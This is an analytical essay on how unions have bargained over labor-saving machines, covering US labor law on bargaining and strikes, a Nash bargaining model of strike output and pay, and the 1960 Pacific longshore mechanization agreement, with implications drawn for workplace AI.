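# What collective bargaining over automation predicts about labor's leverage against advanced AI

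## What unions and employers bargain over when a machine replaces work

In collective bargaining, an employer and its workers' union negotiate pay and working conditions. When the employer brings in a machine that can do part of those workers' jobs, they often bargain over the machine too. Many American unions have accepted the machine in exchange for money, a promise of work until retirement, or a share of the savings for their members, instead of trying to keep it out. These deals raise the question of whether a union that accepts one keeps its power or trades it away.

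Artificial intelligence has revived this question. In November 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, published a brief titled *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. The brief cites limits on surveillance and protections against displacement that unions have already won, and it urges Congress to strengthen collective bargaining. Those gains are real, but a union can win one good contract and later have no way to win another.

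### What each side holds

The employer wants to run the machine with only as many people as the machine needs, and to choose those people. Work rules usually prevent this. A work rule is a contract term or custom that fixes how people do a job, such as the size of a crew. A machine that needs four people saves nothing on wages if the contract requires eight, so the employer is often paying mainly to remove the rule rather than to get consent for the machine.

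The union can refuse to give up the rule, stretch out the talks while expensive equipment sits idle, or call a strike. It can also claim jurisdiction over the new work, which means seeking recognition that the work still belongs to its members even though the machine has changed it. These options make up the union's leverage, which is its ability to win terms the employer would not otherwise grant, mainly by making it costly to refuse.

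A union's jurisdiction over work is weaker than it looks when a second union claims the same work, because the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that administers labor law for most private employers, can decide between them. Littler's *Two Unions Claim the Same Work*, a note by a law firm that represents employers, describes a recent ruling by the full federal appeals court for the western states that once the Board has decided, the losing union cannot defend its actions by arguing that it was only preserving its members' work.

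Most settlements take one of four forms, and a single contract can mix them:

- A buyout is a payment or package of benefits that workers get for surrendering work rules or jobs. West Coast shipping employers set up a fund "in return for" looser rules on crews and cargo handling in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960).
- A job guarantee is a promise not to lay off named current workers, and it does not cover people hired later. New York newspapers gave their printers such a promise for life in the 1970s.
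- A levy is a payment the employer owes for each unit the machine handles or produces. Shipping companies on the Atlantic coast paid one on containers.
- A limit on the machine restricts what the employer may install or what the machine may do. The International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, has a contract that prohibits fully automated equipment.

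These settlements last for different lengths of time. A buyout lasts until workers spend it, and a job guarantee ends with the last person it covers. A levy can bring in money for as long as the machine runs, even if few members still work near it, but someone has to defend it in each contract negotiation. Only a limit on the machine's use keeps the employer dependent on members' labor, so the employer has the most reason to fight it.

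### Three outcomes that can move apart

An automation deal has three outcomes for a union: the pay and security of incumbents (the workers already employed when the two sides sign), the number of members, and leverage in the next contract. Calling a deal good or bad for "the union", as people tend to do, hides the differences among these outcomes.

At a hypothetical parcel depot, 200 unionized sorters each earn $1,000 a week. The company wants to install a sorting machine that needs only 80 people. The union agrees in return for a raise to $1,150 for every sorter and a promise of no layoffs. The company then shrinks the workforce by attrition, meaning it does not replace people who retire, quit or die. If 20 leave each year, the depot has 80 sorters after six years.

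Nobody lost a job unwillingly, and those who stayed earn 15 percent more, but the union has lost 60 percent of its members. Suppose also that supervisors could once move 10 percent of the parcels during a strike, and that with the machine they can move 70 percent. A strike that used to stop 90 percent of the depot's business now stops 30 percent. The union enters its next negotiation with a much weaker strike threat, and it has already traded away the crew rule.

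But if the machine needed specialists whom the company could not replace quickly, the remaining 80 might have more leverage than the 200 ever did. Membership alone therefore doesn't show whether a union traded away its bargaining power.

### When US law makes an employer bargain

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires employers to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these mandatory subjects. Either side may press a mandatory subject to impasse, the point where talks deadlock, and then use economic pressure, such as a strike or lockout. The two sides may also discuss any other lawful subject, but neither may insist on it to impasse.

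The duty to bargain does not require either side to agree. An employer that has bargained in good faith to impasse can generally put its own proposal into effect. The main exception is a term in an unexpired contract, which the employer cannot change without the union's consent. This protection makes a crew size written into a contract valuable to the union.

Is the decision to bring in a machine a mandatory subject? Two Supreme Court cases frame the answer, and neither was about a machine.

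The earlier case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964). Four days before a contract expired in 1959, a manufacturer in Emeryville, California, told its maintenance workers' union that it would give their work to a contractor and that negotiating a new contract would be "pointless". It expected to save about $225,000 a year. The Court held that the company should have bargained first, because the contractor's employees would do the same work in the same plant and the company was investing no capital. The savings also came from matters that unions and employers regularly bargain over, such as staffing, benefits and overtime. The justices upheld an order to reopen the maintenance operation and reinstate the workers with back pay.

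In 1981, however, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* that a maintenance company had no duty to bargain over its decision to end a contract with a nursing home and dismiss the employees who worked there. The company had quarreled with the home over its fee. The majority reasoned that when a management decision has a substantial impact on jobs, the law should require bargaining only if the benefit to labor relations and the bargaining process outweighs the burden on the business. The company still had to bargain over the effects of its decision, such as severance pay, "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time".

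In decision bargaining, a union can still offer something that changes the employer's mind, while in effects bargaining it is asking for compensation after the employer has decided. Justice Brennan, dissenting in 1981, complained that the majority's test weighed only management's interests, and pointed to Chrysler, which had recently survived partly through concessions from its union. The majority thought a union could offer such concessions while bargaining over effects. Brennan seems to be right in the case of machines, since a wage cut is worth much less to an employer that has already paid for the equipment.

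In 1981 the Supreme Court said in a footnote that it was expressing no view on automation. Justice Stewart had addressed it in 1964, in a separate opinion in *Fibreboard* that two other justices joined. He placed investment in labor-saving machinery at "the core of entrepreneurial control", outside the duty to bargain. His opinion is influential, but it was not the Court's holding. The 1981 majority also listed work rules and production quotas among the matters that are almost entirely about the employment relationship. An employer may therefore be free to buy a machine without bargaining but still have to bargain over how many people run it.

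Since 1981 the Board and the lower courts have mostly decided these cases by looking at the employer's motive. An employer must bargain over a decision based on labor costs, but only over the effects of a decision that changes the nature or direction of the business. The few rulings on machines tend to favor unions, though they are weak evidence. In two cases from before 1981, the Board held that employers had to bargain before automating union members' work. Later, a federal appeals court ruled against a cinema company that had blamed new technology for its layoffs of projectionists. The layoffs came years after the equipment was introduced, and the judges concluded that the company had made them to cut labor costs.

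An employer that dismisses its call-center staff and rents software to answer the same calls looks much like Fibreboard, because the work stays the same, the change requires little capital, and the wage bill falls. An employer that uses AI to make a product it could not make before looks more like a business changing direction. Many real cases will involve both, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on how to treat them.

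### What an employer must do today

The duty to bargain is clearer when new technology changes jobs without abolishing them, as much of it does. In *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026), an interview published by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, former NLRB chair Marvin Kaplan said that a unionized employer must bargain in good faith before introducing AI that affects terms and conditions of employment. Even if a contract expressly allows the AI, Kaplan said, the employer generally has to bargain over its effects. His view carries some weight because his clients would prefer the opposite. But most of his examples concern scheduling, monitoring and discipline, and they don't settle whether an employer must bargain over a purchase that eliminates the jobs.

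Employers can also try to get unions to give up the right to bargain over future changes. Many contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lists things the employer may do on its own, and the two sides dispute how specific it must be. Vedder Price's *NLRB Weakens Ability of Employers to Rely on Management Rights Clauses* describes a company that put cameras in all 400 of its trucks without bargaining and cited such a clause as justification. In December 2024 the Board used that case to replace a 2019 test, which had made it easier for employers to skip bargaining, with an older and stricter rule. Under that rule, a union loses its right to bargain over a change only if it has clearly and unmistakably given that right up, as the NLRB's *Board Returns to 'Clear and Unmistakable Waiver' Standard* explains.

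Kaplan described the strict rule as still in force in August 2026, but it may not last. That month the Senate confirmed a third Republican member of the Board. In *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*, Law360 expected the agency to start rethinking union-friendly Biden-era precedents. By September the new majority had reversed the first of these, on discipline for workers' outbursts, Law360 reported in *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. A union that wants a say over AI is safer writing it into the contract than relying on the Board's default.

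### Who can lose a job by striking

The threat of a strike backs all of this bargaining, but US law makes striking risky. The NLRB's *The Right to Strike* classifies lawful strikers who want a concession such as higher pay or better conditions as economic strikers. Their employer cannot fire them, but it can hire permanent replacements under a rule that dates to the Supreme Court's 1938 *Mackay* decision. If replacements hold the jobs when the strikers offer unconditionally to return, the NLRB says the strikers are entitled to be recalled only when a job they can do opens up, and only if they haven't found equivalent work in the meantime. The labor-law blog OnLabor observes that, for the worker, being permanently replaced is often no different from being fired.

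Unfair-labor-practice strikers are protesting something illegal that the employer did. The employer cannot fire or permanently replace them. When the strike ends, it must take back any who haven't committed serious misconduct, even if that means dismissing their replacements.

This makes the question that the Supreme Court left open more important. If an employer had a duty to bargain over a machine and refused, it broke the law, and workers who strike in protest keep their claim to their jobs. If the decision belonged to management, a strike to block the machine may be unlawful, and the employer may discharge the people who took part. It is safer for the union to strike over pay, severance or crew sizes, which are mandatory subjects of bargaining, but that is an economic strike, so the employer can replace the strikers. Recall rights may not help them much if machines take their jobs, because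 there may be no replacement workers who could quit and create openings.

Contracts commonly include a no-strike clause, and an employer can discharge workers who break it unless they are protesting certain unfair labor practices. A union therefore usually has the most leverage over a new machine when the contract expires, which gives the employer some reason to install it well before then. The PRO Act, a bill the Economic Policy Institute supports, would ban employers from permanently replacing strikers.

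### Longshoremen, printers and telephone operators

Most of the evidence on how these bargains turned out comes from three American occupations. One is longshoremen, who load and unload ships. From the 1950s onward, containers and other equipment let far fewer of them move far more cargo. While employers still needed large crews, longshore unions on both coasts began bargaining over what workers would get for accepting the equipment.

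Newspaper printers set the type for the paper until computers let reporters and advertising staff do it from a keyboard. In several cities, the printers' union gave up control of the composing room, where its members set type, in exchange for lifetime job guarantees.

Telephone operators connected calls by hand at switchboards, and automatic exchanges took over that work over several decades. Unlike employers in the other two occupations, the telephone companies automated much of the work without negotiating what workers would get in return.

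## How a machine that runs during a strike changes the bargain

A strike costs both sides money, and how much each would have to live on during a strike largely determines what they settle for without one. The mathematician John Nash published a solution to this kind of bargaining problem in 1950. Applied to a crew and its employer, his solution requires only four quantities, and a new machine can change three of them at once.

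### The model

Suppose an employer and a crew are bargaining over W, the crew's total pay for a day. R is the employer's daily revenue minus all costs except the crew's pay. If the two sides agree, the crew gets W and the employer keeps R − W.

If they don't agree, the crew strikes. Strike output, m, is the share of normal output the employer can keep producing while union members are out. During the strike, the employer takes in mR a day and pays the crew nothing. The strikers live on s, their total income from strike pay and temporary jobs.

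Neither side will sign a deal that leaves it worse off than a strike would. The crew therefore needs at least s and the employer at least mR, which leaves (1 − m)R − s to divide. Nash's solution, in the version that allows for unequal strength, picks the W that makes this product as large as possible:

(W − s)^b × ((1 − m)R − W)^(1 − b)

The first bracket is the crew's gain from settling, and the second is the employer's. The exponent b is the union's bargaining weight, a number between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives b/(W − s) = (1 − b)/((1 − m)R − W), and solving that for W gives

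W = b(1 − m)R + (1 − b)s

(1 − m)R is the revenue that a strike would stop, and the union gets a share b of it. The first term is therefore zero if the employer can run at full output without the crew. The second term reflects how well the crew can live during a strike, since people with some income can hold out longer.

The weight b stands for whatever else affects the split, and the usual interpretation is patience. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) considers a game in which the two sides take turns making offers and each refusal delays a settlement. It shows that the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle quickly becomes negligible.

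The right value for s is the workers' income during the dispute, not the wage at their best alternative job, because a threat to quit for a worse job isn't credible. But strike funds do run out, and the alternative job can then affect the settlement. *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining* (Barth, 1991) considers an alternative job that pays more than workers would get by bargaining on without strike pay, but less than they would get by bargaining with endless strike pay. In that case, they settle for a weighted average of the alternative job's wage and the wage that endless strike pay would have won. The sooner the fund will run out, the more weight the alternative job's wage gets.

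Nobody strikes in this model, because both sides know all the numbers and settle at once. *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, by Cramton and Tracy, attributes real strikes to the union not knowing how much the employer can afford to pay. An employer that can afford little may sit through a strike to prove it. The full-information model also leaves out other kinds of pressure, such as a consumer boycott that continues after a deal.

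### A crew of ten becomes a crew of four

In this example, b is 1/2, so the two sides split the gains from settling equally. An employer has ten workers and cannot operate without them. Each worker could earn 2 a day elsewhere, either in a temporary job during a strike or in a permanent one after a layoff. The employer then installs a machine that raises revenue, needs only four workers and keeps 60 percent of output going during a strike.

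| | Before the machine | After it | After it, if a strike stopped the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily revenue, R | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Strike output, m | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Workers | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Crew's income on strike, s | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Crew's total pay, W | 60 | 30 | 69 |
| Pay per worker | 6 | 7.50 | 17.25 |
| Employer keeps | 40 | 100 | 61 |
| Employer's income during a strike | 0 | 78 | 0 |

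The four workers who stay get a raise from 6 to 7.50 a day, but a day's strike now costs the employer 22 instead of 40. The six who leave earn 2 each elsewhere, so the original ten together earn 42 a day, 18 less than before, while the employer gains 60. A survey of wages at this workplace would record only the raise, so the union would appear to be doing well.

Since the employer gains more than the workers lose, a deal is possible. Any payment to the ten between 18 and 60 a day leaves both sides better off than they were before the machine. (The example ignores the purchase price of the machine, which would lower the upper limit.)

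In the last column the machine is just as productive, but it stops when the crew walks out. The original ten workers have 81 a day between them, counting what the six who lose their jobs earn elsewhere, and they gain from the machine without any special compensation. With these numbers, they break even when strike output is about 0.32. The workers become poorer as a group because the machine keeps running during a strike, as automatic telephone exchanges later did, and not because of the six lost jobs alone.

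### Evidence that strike output affects pay

A manufacturer with a full warehouse can keep selling during a strike, so until the stock runs out, it has much the same effect as goods produced during the strike. Coles and Hildreth (2000), in *Wage Bargaining, Inventories, and Union Legislation*, used this effect to test the theory in Britain, where laws passed in 1980 and 1982 changed unions' ability to mount effective picket lines. In their model, a bigger stock lowers the wage if the employer can sell from it, but raises the wage if pickets can block deliveries, because the strike then ties up more goods.

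After 1982, union wages were lower where inventories were larger, a pattern Coles and Hildreth did not find in earlier years. Union workers' pay advantage also shrank, but that proves little by itself because much else was changing for British unions in the early 1980s. The new link between wages and inventories is harder to attribute to those other changes.

Laws that stop employers from hiring replacements during a strike should lower m and raise pay. *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* (Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy, 1999) examined large private-sector contracts in Canada from 1967 to 1993. Under a ban on replacements, strikes lasted longer and real wages were about 4 percent higher, with an implied long-run effect of around 14 percent.

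The size of that effect is uncertain. Only three provinces had bans, two of them for just the last few months of the data, so most of the evidence comes from Quebec. An earlier study by John Budd, which used only manufacturing data through 1985, found no effect on wages. Cramton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Budd's narrower sample.

### A promise the employer can reopen

Suppose the employer offers the crew of ten an extra 30 a day for as long as the machine runs. That offer is well inside the range where both sides gain. The union agrees, the employer installs the machine, and a few years later the contract expires.

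The employer now pays 30 in wages and 30 in compensation and keeps 70 of its 130, but in a strike it would keep 78. It would therefore rather have a permanent strike than go on paying, and the union can't threaten anything worse. The employer might not keep even a promise of 18, the least the ten should have accepted. It would pay that much to avoid an endless strike, but it doesn't have to, because in a new negotiation with the machine in place the crew would get 30 in total and no compensation.

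A union that sees this coming may refuse the deal and strike while it still can. The political scientist Robert Powell studied the same problem among states and rival factions. His *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* shows that two sides can end up in a costly fight even when neither is uncertain about anything. This happens when one side is losing power so fast that the other can't make up the loss with what it has now, and nobody can guarantee what the stronger side will give later.

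In the example, 18 a day for ten years, at 250 working days a year, comes to 45,000 before interest. Paying the workers that amount in advance would take four and a half years of the employer's profit before the machine, which was 10,000 a year, and the employer would still have to buy the machine. A large company can borrow that much, which is one reason to expect rich employers to offer buyouts and poor ones to end up in fights with their workers.

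Unlike warring states, employers and unions have courts and arbitrators to enforce their contracts. But an employer's promises may lapse when the contract expires. OnLabor's *Determining Whether Retiree Benefits Vest for Life* describes how about 500 retirees sued M&G Polymers after the company told them to start contributing to their health costs. Like many such agreements, their union's contract didn't say whether the benefit was for life. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower court in 2015. According to Justia's *M&G Polymers USA, LLC v. Tackett* (2015), the justices held that contractual obligations ordinarily end with the bargaining agreement, and that courts should not turn ambiguous wording into a lifetime promise. A union can still win a lifetime promise, but the contract has to state it.

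The employer has a similar worry, that once it has paid for equipment that is useless without the crew, the union can demand a larger share of the proceeds. *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) showed that this raises the effective price of capital, and raises it more when the union is more powerful. Above some level of power, the union also loses from the lack of a binding contract. A machine with high strike output largely frees the employer from this worry but leaves the union with its own.

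### Four ways to secure the money

A lump sum paid before installation is safest for the workers because the employer can't take it back. In the example, each of the ten would want about 4,500, or somewhat less after allowing for interest. But it is hard to agree on a figure before anyone knows how well the machine works. If strike output turns out to be 0.9 instead of 0.6, the workers will have accepted too little and have no way to ask for more.

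A funded trust spreads payments out while keeping the money away from the employer. Money already paid in is secure, but the union has to win future contributions in later contracts. Money in a pension trust is also safer than promised health coverage, because federal law sets strict rules for funding pensions and for when workers gain a permanent right to them, and exempts health plans from those rules.

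A levy removes the need to guess how productive the machine will be. In the example, a levy of 14 percent of revenue would give the workers their 18 a day, and more if business grew. It is also the arrangement most vulnerable to renegotiation, because the workers receive almost all the money later.

A long contract postpones renegotiation, but it usually bars the union from striking during its term, and the employer may install a second machine before it ends. Some Canadian jurisdictions dealt with this by letting the union reopen its contract when the employer changed its technology. In the data that Cramton and colleagues studied, these rules were associated with a 4 to 5 percentage point increase in the chance of a strike at the next renewal. They were also associated with lower pay settlements, which suggests that unions were giving up wages for job security. Arbitration is another option.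 In Gabuthy and Muthoo's model (*Bargaining and Hold-up*, 2018), access to an arbitrator can partly substitute for a contract that covers every eventuality.

Money is generally safer the earlier the employer pays it, but early payments go to the workers who are there at the time.

### Who gets a vote

Suppose the employer offers each of the ten current workers 8 a day until retirement, whether or not there is work for them, if the union gives up its rule on crew size. Suppose also that a court will enforce this promise after the contract expires. The offer costs 80 a day, so the employer keeps 50, up from 40. Each worker gets 8 instead of 6, so all ten would probably vote for it.

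When they have all retired, four new people do the work at 7.50 each, and the employer keeps 100. Six others, who would have had jobs at 6 a day under the old rule, earn 2 elsewhere, and they had no vote because they had not been hired.

Members who vote for cash may sometimes be selfish, but the vote is poor evidence of what they wanted for their successors. A levy or a future crew size would protect those successors only if later contracts kept it, and the union would have less leverage in negotiating them. Even a union that cared equally about both generations might therefore take the money now.

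Some unions do refuse. In the model Dowrick and Spencer (1994) present in *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation*, opposition tends to come from unions that put more weight on jobs than on pay and expect wages to have little effect on employment. Such unions are more often organized by craft or industry than by company. The mix of members may also matter. Parker (2022), in *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation*, points to New York's newspaper typographers, who all had the same occupation and held off automation for over a decade. If a machine threatens everyone in the union, no group of members stands to gain from accepting it.

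### When higher pay costs few jobs

The strike model covers a single negotiation. Over a longer period the employer can respond to higher pay by hiring fewer people, and a union is in a stronger position if that response is small. The economists Alfred Marshall and John Hicks identified four conditions that make it small:

- Customers keep buying when the price of the product goes up.
- The employer can't easily replace these workers with machines or other workers.
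- The replacements get much more expensive as employers try to buy more of them.
- The group's pay is a small part of the employer's total costs.

The last condition, a small share of costs, protects workers only if customers can switch away from the product more easily than the employer can replace the workers.

A new machine weakens the second of these conditions. But in the example the crew's pay also falls from 60 percent of R to 23 percent, so a raise for the remaining four would hardly affect the price of the product. If the machine still can't run without them, they are in a very strong bargaining position. Software may not meet the third condition, since a supplier can usually sell another copy without its costs rising much.

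### The effect of a machine nobody has bought

A machine can lower pay even if the employer never installs it. Suppose one is for sale, but is so expensive that the employer would keep only 45 a day after paying for it. The employer would still buy it, because it keeps 40 now. The union can prevent the purchase by accepting 55 in total pay instead of 60, which leaves the employer with 45 without the machine. Nobody loses a job, but pay drops by 8 percent.

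Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, build this idea into a model of the whole economy. In the model, the threat of automation weakens workers in wage negotiations, and the threat grows during booms. Wages then rise less in booms than they otherwise would, and unemployment swings more widely. Leduc and Liu had earlier linked the same threat to slow wage growth and to labor's falling share of national income. The 2024 model describes people looking for jobs and doesn't include strikes, so it supports the general mechanism more than any prediction about unions.

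The evidence on unions is mixed. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, found in US survey data that the threat of automation lowered wages in jobs open to it, and more so where unions were stronger. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, studied German manufacturing and found that exposure to robots increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. Both can be right because they measured different outcomes. Arnoud looked at wages, and union members may have had more to lose. Byambasuren looked at the gap between what workers add to revenue and what they earn, which a strong union may keep from widening even when wages fall.

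The threat of automation can also raise pay for some workers. Byambasuren cites research on American teamsters, the drivers of horse-drawn wagons, in the early years of the motor truck. Young workers avoided the occupation because it had no future, so employers had to pay more to those who entered it.

### Whether high pay brings the machine sooner

A union's success in raising wages may be part of the reason an employer buys a machine. If a worker earns 6 and could earn 2 elsewhere, a machine that does the job for 4 saves the employer 2. But the economy as a whole loses 2, because it uses resources worth 4 to free a worker who then produces only 2.

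*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) argues that this happened on a large scale in the United States between 1980 and 2016. It estimates that automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35 percent more than their time was worth elsewhere, and that targeting these well-paid jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains. The paper attributes such high pay to licensing rules and to employers who pay extra to get better work, as well as to bargaining, so these figures don't isolate the effect of unions. Its model also holds the pay premium fixed, whereas a union that can bargain over wages and jobs together could accept 3.50 and keep the work.

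Wage restraint has a limit. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how falling wages shrink the savings from automation and slow it down. Once pay approaches the cost of the machine, no firm gains by automating, but the workers who kept their jobs earn little more than that cost.

Employers may also buy machines specifically to escape strikes. In the model in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022), workers can demand more when a stoppage would leave expensive equipment idle, so firms invest in robots that can run without them and spend less on equipment that needs operators. Robots are in fact more common in countries with labor-friendly institutions, but Presidente's data are too coarse to establish the cause.

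The crew example shows the same incentive. Suppose a machine adds nothing to normal revenue and replaces none of the ten workers, but raises strike output from 0 to 0.6. The crew's total pay falls from 60 to 30, so the machine is worth 30 a day to the employer even if no strike ever happens. If the union's bargaining weight were 3/4 instead of 1/2, the machine would be worth 45 a day.

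## Pacific longshoremen: work rules sold for pay and security

In 1960 the longshoremen of California, Oregon and Washington sold most of their work rules. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), let employers bring in machines and shrink crews. In return, the employers put about $29 million into a fund for the men then on the register. The union went on winning good contracts for decades.

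### Control of the docks in the 1950s

Before 1934, company bosses picked each day's workers from a crowd at the pier. A strike that year, which grew into a general strike in San Francisco, led to a hiring hall in each port. Employers and the union formally ran the halls together, but union members elected the dispatchers, who gave jobs first to whoever had worked least.

According to Boyden's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed*, small groups had so much power because the hiring halls were the only source of workers and members would not replace a gang that had walked off. A short stoppage over a grievance could therefore wipe out an employer's profits. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, puts the number of these local stoppages at about 1,300 between 1934 and 1948.

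The longshoremen used this power to set work rules. A sling could carry no more than 2,100 pounds of cargo. Gangs normally had eight men in the ship's hold, even though most jobs needed only two to four at any moment. According to Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, four would work while the other four drank coffee and played cards. The rules also required double handling, in which cargo that reached the dock on a pallet had to come off it, touch the dock and go back onto a pallet before it went aboard.

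The union was strong, but it had several reasons to sell its work rules. Trucks and railroads were taking coastal cargo from ships, and union leaders thought the government might step in if they held out. Because the register had been frozen since 1948, many members were close to retirement, and cash and pensions appealed to them. Union officials also told members that mechanization was already weakening their power to resist, and that they should sell the rules while employers would still pay for them.

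### What the 1960 agreement exchanged

The employers bargained together as the Pacific Maritime Association. Their main gains in the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement were these:

- **Sling loads.** The 2,100-pound limit survived only where longshoremen built the load and the method and number of men had not changed. Otherwise the employer set the weight, "within safe and practical limits".
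- **Double handling.** This ended. But the union kept jurisdiction over sorting, piling and moving cargo on the dock. An employer could leave such work undone, but could not give it to anyone else.
- **Gang sizes.** The minimum in the hold fell to four men. Employers had to add four more for loading cargo by hand, and two for unloading it.
- **New methods.** If the two sides could not agree on a crew for a new method, the employer's number took effect at once, and the union could challenge it through the grievance procedure and arbitration.
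- **Stoppages.** Men had to keep working during a dispute unless there was a genuine safety issue. An illegal stoppage could cut the employers' payments by up to $13,650 a day, which was roughly the fund's whole daily income.

The agreement prohibited speed-up, but defined it narrowly as an onerous workload on an individual worker. Higher output from machines or from dropping old restrictions did not count as speed-up.

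The fund started with $1.5 million that the employers had promised in 1959, and they added $5 million a year for five and a half years. Keesling reports that $3 million of each year's money was for retirement, death and similar benefits. A man with 25 years in the industry could collect $7,920 when he retired at 65, or take it as early-retirement income from 62. The other $2 million backed a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week, which applied only if machines or the new rules reduced the work, not if trade slumped. If the money ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion.

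All of this went to "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, known as Class A men. Two other groups had no claim on the fund. The first was Class B, which the two sides had started recruiting in 1959. Weir (2012), in *Effects of automation in the lives of longshoremen*, an essay written around 1983, describes how B men paid dues but could not join the union, and had to take the heavy work in the hold after A men had chosen their jobs. Below them were the casuals, who had no registration and whom Weir calls the first total victims of automation. In some years of the 1950s, casuals did as much as a tenth of San Francisco's longshore work.

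Members ratified the agreement by about two to one. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a working longshoreman, objected that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited.

### The fund against the savings

The employers gained much more than they paid. Keesling cites an estimate by Max Kossoris in the *Monthly Labor Review* that they had gained a net $120 million by 1966, or about four dollars for every dollar in the fund. Carlsson puts the industry's savings over the same contract at about $200 million, which would make the fund about 15 percent of that. Neither figure is precise. The employers kept detailed productivity records from 1960 to 1963, then stopped because they could not separate the effects of new machines, changes in cargo and the end of the old rules.

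Keesling's own estimate is far larger, about $4.1 billion by 1977. It is the cost of the extra hours employers would have needed to move each year's cargo at 1960 productivity. But employers would hardly have moved 1977's cargo with 1960 methods at 1977 wages, and much of that sum was therefore never available to share. The same calculation for 1961 to mid-1966 gives about $130 million, close to Kossoris's figure.

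The price that Harry Bridges, the union's president, accepted was reasonable at the time. Pacific ports handled only 494,000 tons of cargo in containers in 1960, and nobody could know that they would handle 8.7 million tons in 1970. Most of the early savings came from dropping rules rather than from new equipment, according to research by Paul Hartman that Keesling cites. The contract was also short enough for the union to ask for more in 1966. Besides the fund, members gained a one-fifth increase in the basic hourly wage between 1960 and 1965.

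For a while the employers were slower to mechanize than the union wanted. Longshoremen had to work harder to move bigger loads without more machinery, and they called these "Bridges loads". In 1963 Bridges demanded that the use of machines be compulsory. The shipping lines were reluctant to spend the money, and in 1965 an arbitrator ordered them to provide more forklifts and winches (Air Freight News, *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path*, 2023).

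The wage guarantee was never needed. Trade grew, partly because of the Vietnam War, and average hours never fell below 35 a week. By 1966 the unspent guarantee money had reached $13 million, and each eligible A man got $1,223 of it.

The second contract, from 1966 to 1971, dropped the guarantee. The employers agreed to pay in another $34.5 million, and the retirement payment rose to $13,000 for men of 62 or older with 25 years' service. A man who kept working after he qualified lost $83.33 of that payment each month, up to a total of $3,000, so the employers were paying older workers to leave sooner. The employers also won the right to hire "steady men", skilled operators who reported to one company instead of going through the hiring hall. Union members approved the contract by seven to five, a smaller margin than for the first.

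### More cargo from fewer hours

Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director until 1967, took part in the 1960 negotiations and later wrote a history of the agreement. The productivity index, registration figures and earnings below are Fairley's, as reported in Air Freight News. The other figures come from Keesling, whose own productivity index is almost identical to Fairley's.

| | 1960 | 1970 | 1977 |
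|---|---|---|---|
| Tons per hour of labor (1960 = 100) | 100 | 239 | 562 |
| Longshore hours, millions | 23.8 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Labor cost per hour | $4.13 | $6.94 | $15.53 |
| Labor cost per ton | $4.94 | $3.46 | $3.31 |
| Registered workforce | 16,002 | 14,381 | – |
| Average yearly earnings, A men | – | $8,626 | $16,410 |

Between 1960 and 1977, the cost of an hour of labor nearly quadrupled, but the labor cost of moving a ton fell by a third, even before adjusting for inflation. Employers could afford large raises because each hour of work moved so much more cargo. Tonnage nearly tripled. Without that growth, the same rise in productivity would have cut hours by 82 percent instead of by half.

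The registered Pacific workforce fell by 10 percent in the 1960s, entirely through attrition, while the workforce on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts fell by about a third. No registered Pacific longshoreman lost his place to automation, as even Weir, a severe critic of the agreement, accepts.

### Whether the workforce shrank by 90 percent

The Pacific Maritime Association's *2025 PMA Annual Report* lists a registered workforce of 15,759, almost the same as in 1960. In 2025, West Coast ports handled the equivalent of 16.8 million loaded twenty-foot containers, and employers paid $2.5 billion in wages.

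The two workforce totals may not count the same people. The modern one includes clerks, who handle cargo records, and foremen, and it combines Class A with Class B. Air Freight News does not specify which groups Fairley's totals cover. The Pacific Maritime Association's *2023 PMA Annual Report* (2025) lists 13,938 longshore workers, 1,790 clerks and 674 foremen in 2023. The number of longshoremen fell by 13 percent between 1960 and 2023 if Fairley counted them alone, but if Fairley counted all three groups, the total rose slightly.

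But the recovery is recent. The Pacific Maritime Association says the workforce has grown by 50 percent since 2002, which implies it had only about 10,500 people that year. Membership therefore fell by roughly a third before rising trade with Asia restored it.

According to the website that hosts Weir's essay, the union traded away 90 percent of the workforce. Boyden made a more careful claim in the early 1970s, that containers might eventually make 90 percent of longshoremen's jobs obsolete. A 90 percent cut is about right for the labor needed to move a given amount of cargo. Weir reports that two large shipping lines, Matson and Sea-Land, found their container terminals 13 to 18 times as productive as the old methods, which means at least 92 percent less labor per ton.

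Some individual ports lost nearly all their longshoremen. Weir quotes a longshoreman from Hilo, Hawaii, where bulk sugar ships reduced the workforce from 370 to 35. San Francisco's waterfront lost most of its cargo to Oakland, which had room to store containers. But across the Pacific coast, growth in trade offset most of the fall in labor per ton, and the workforce never shrank by anything like 90 percent.

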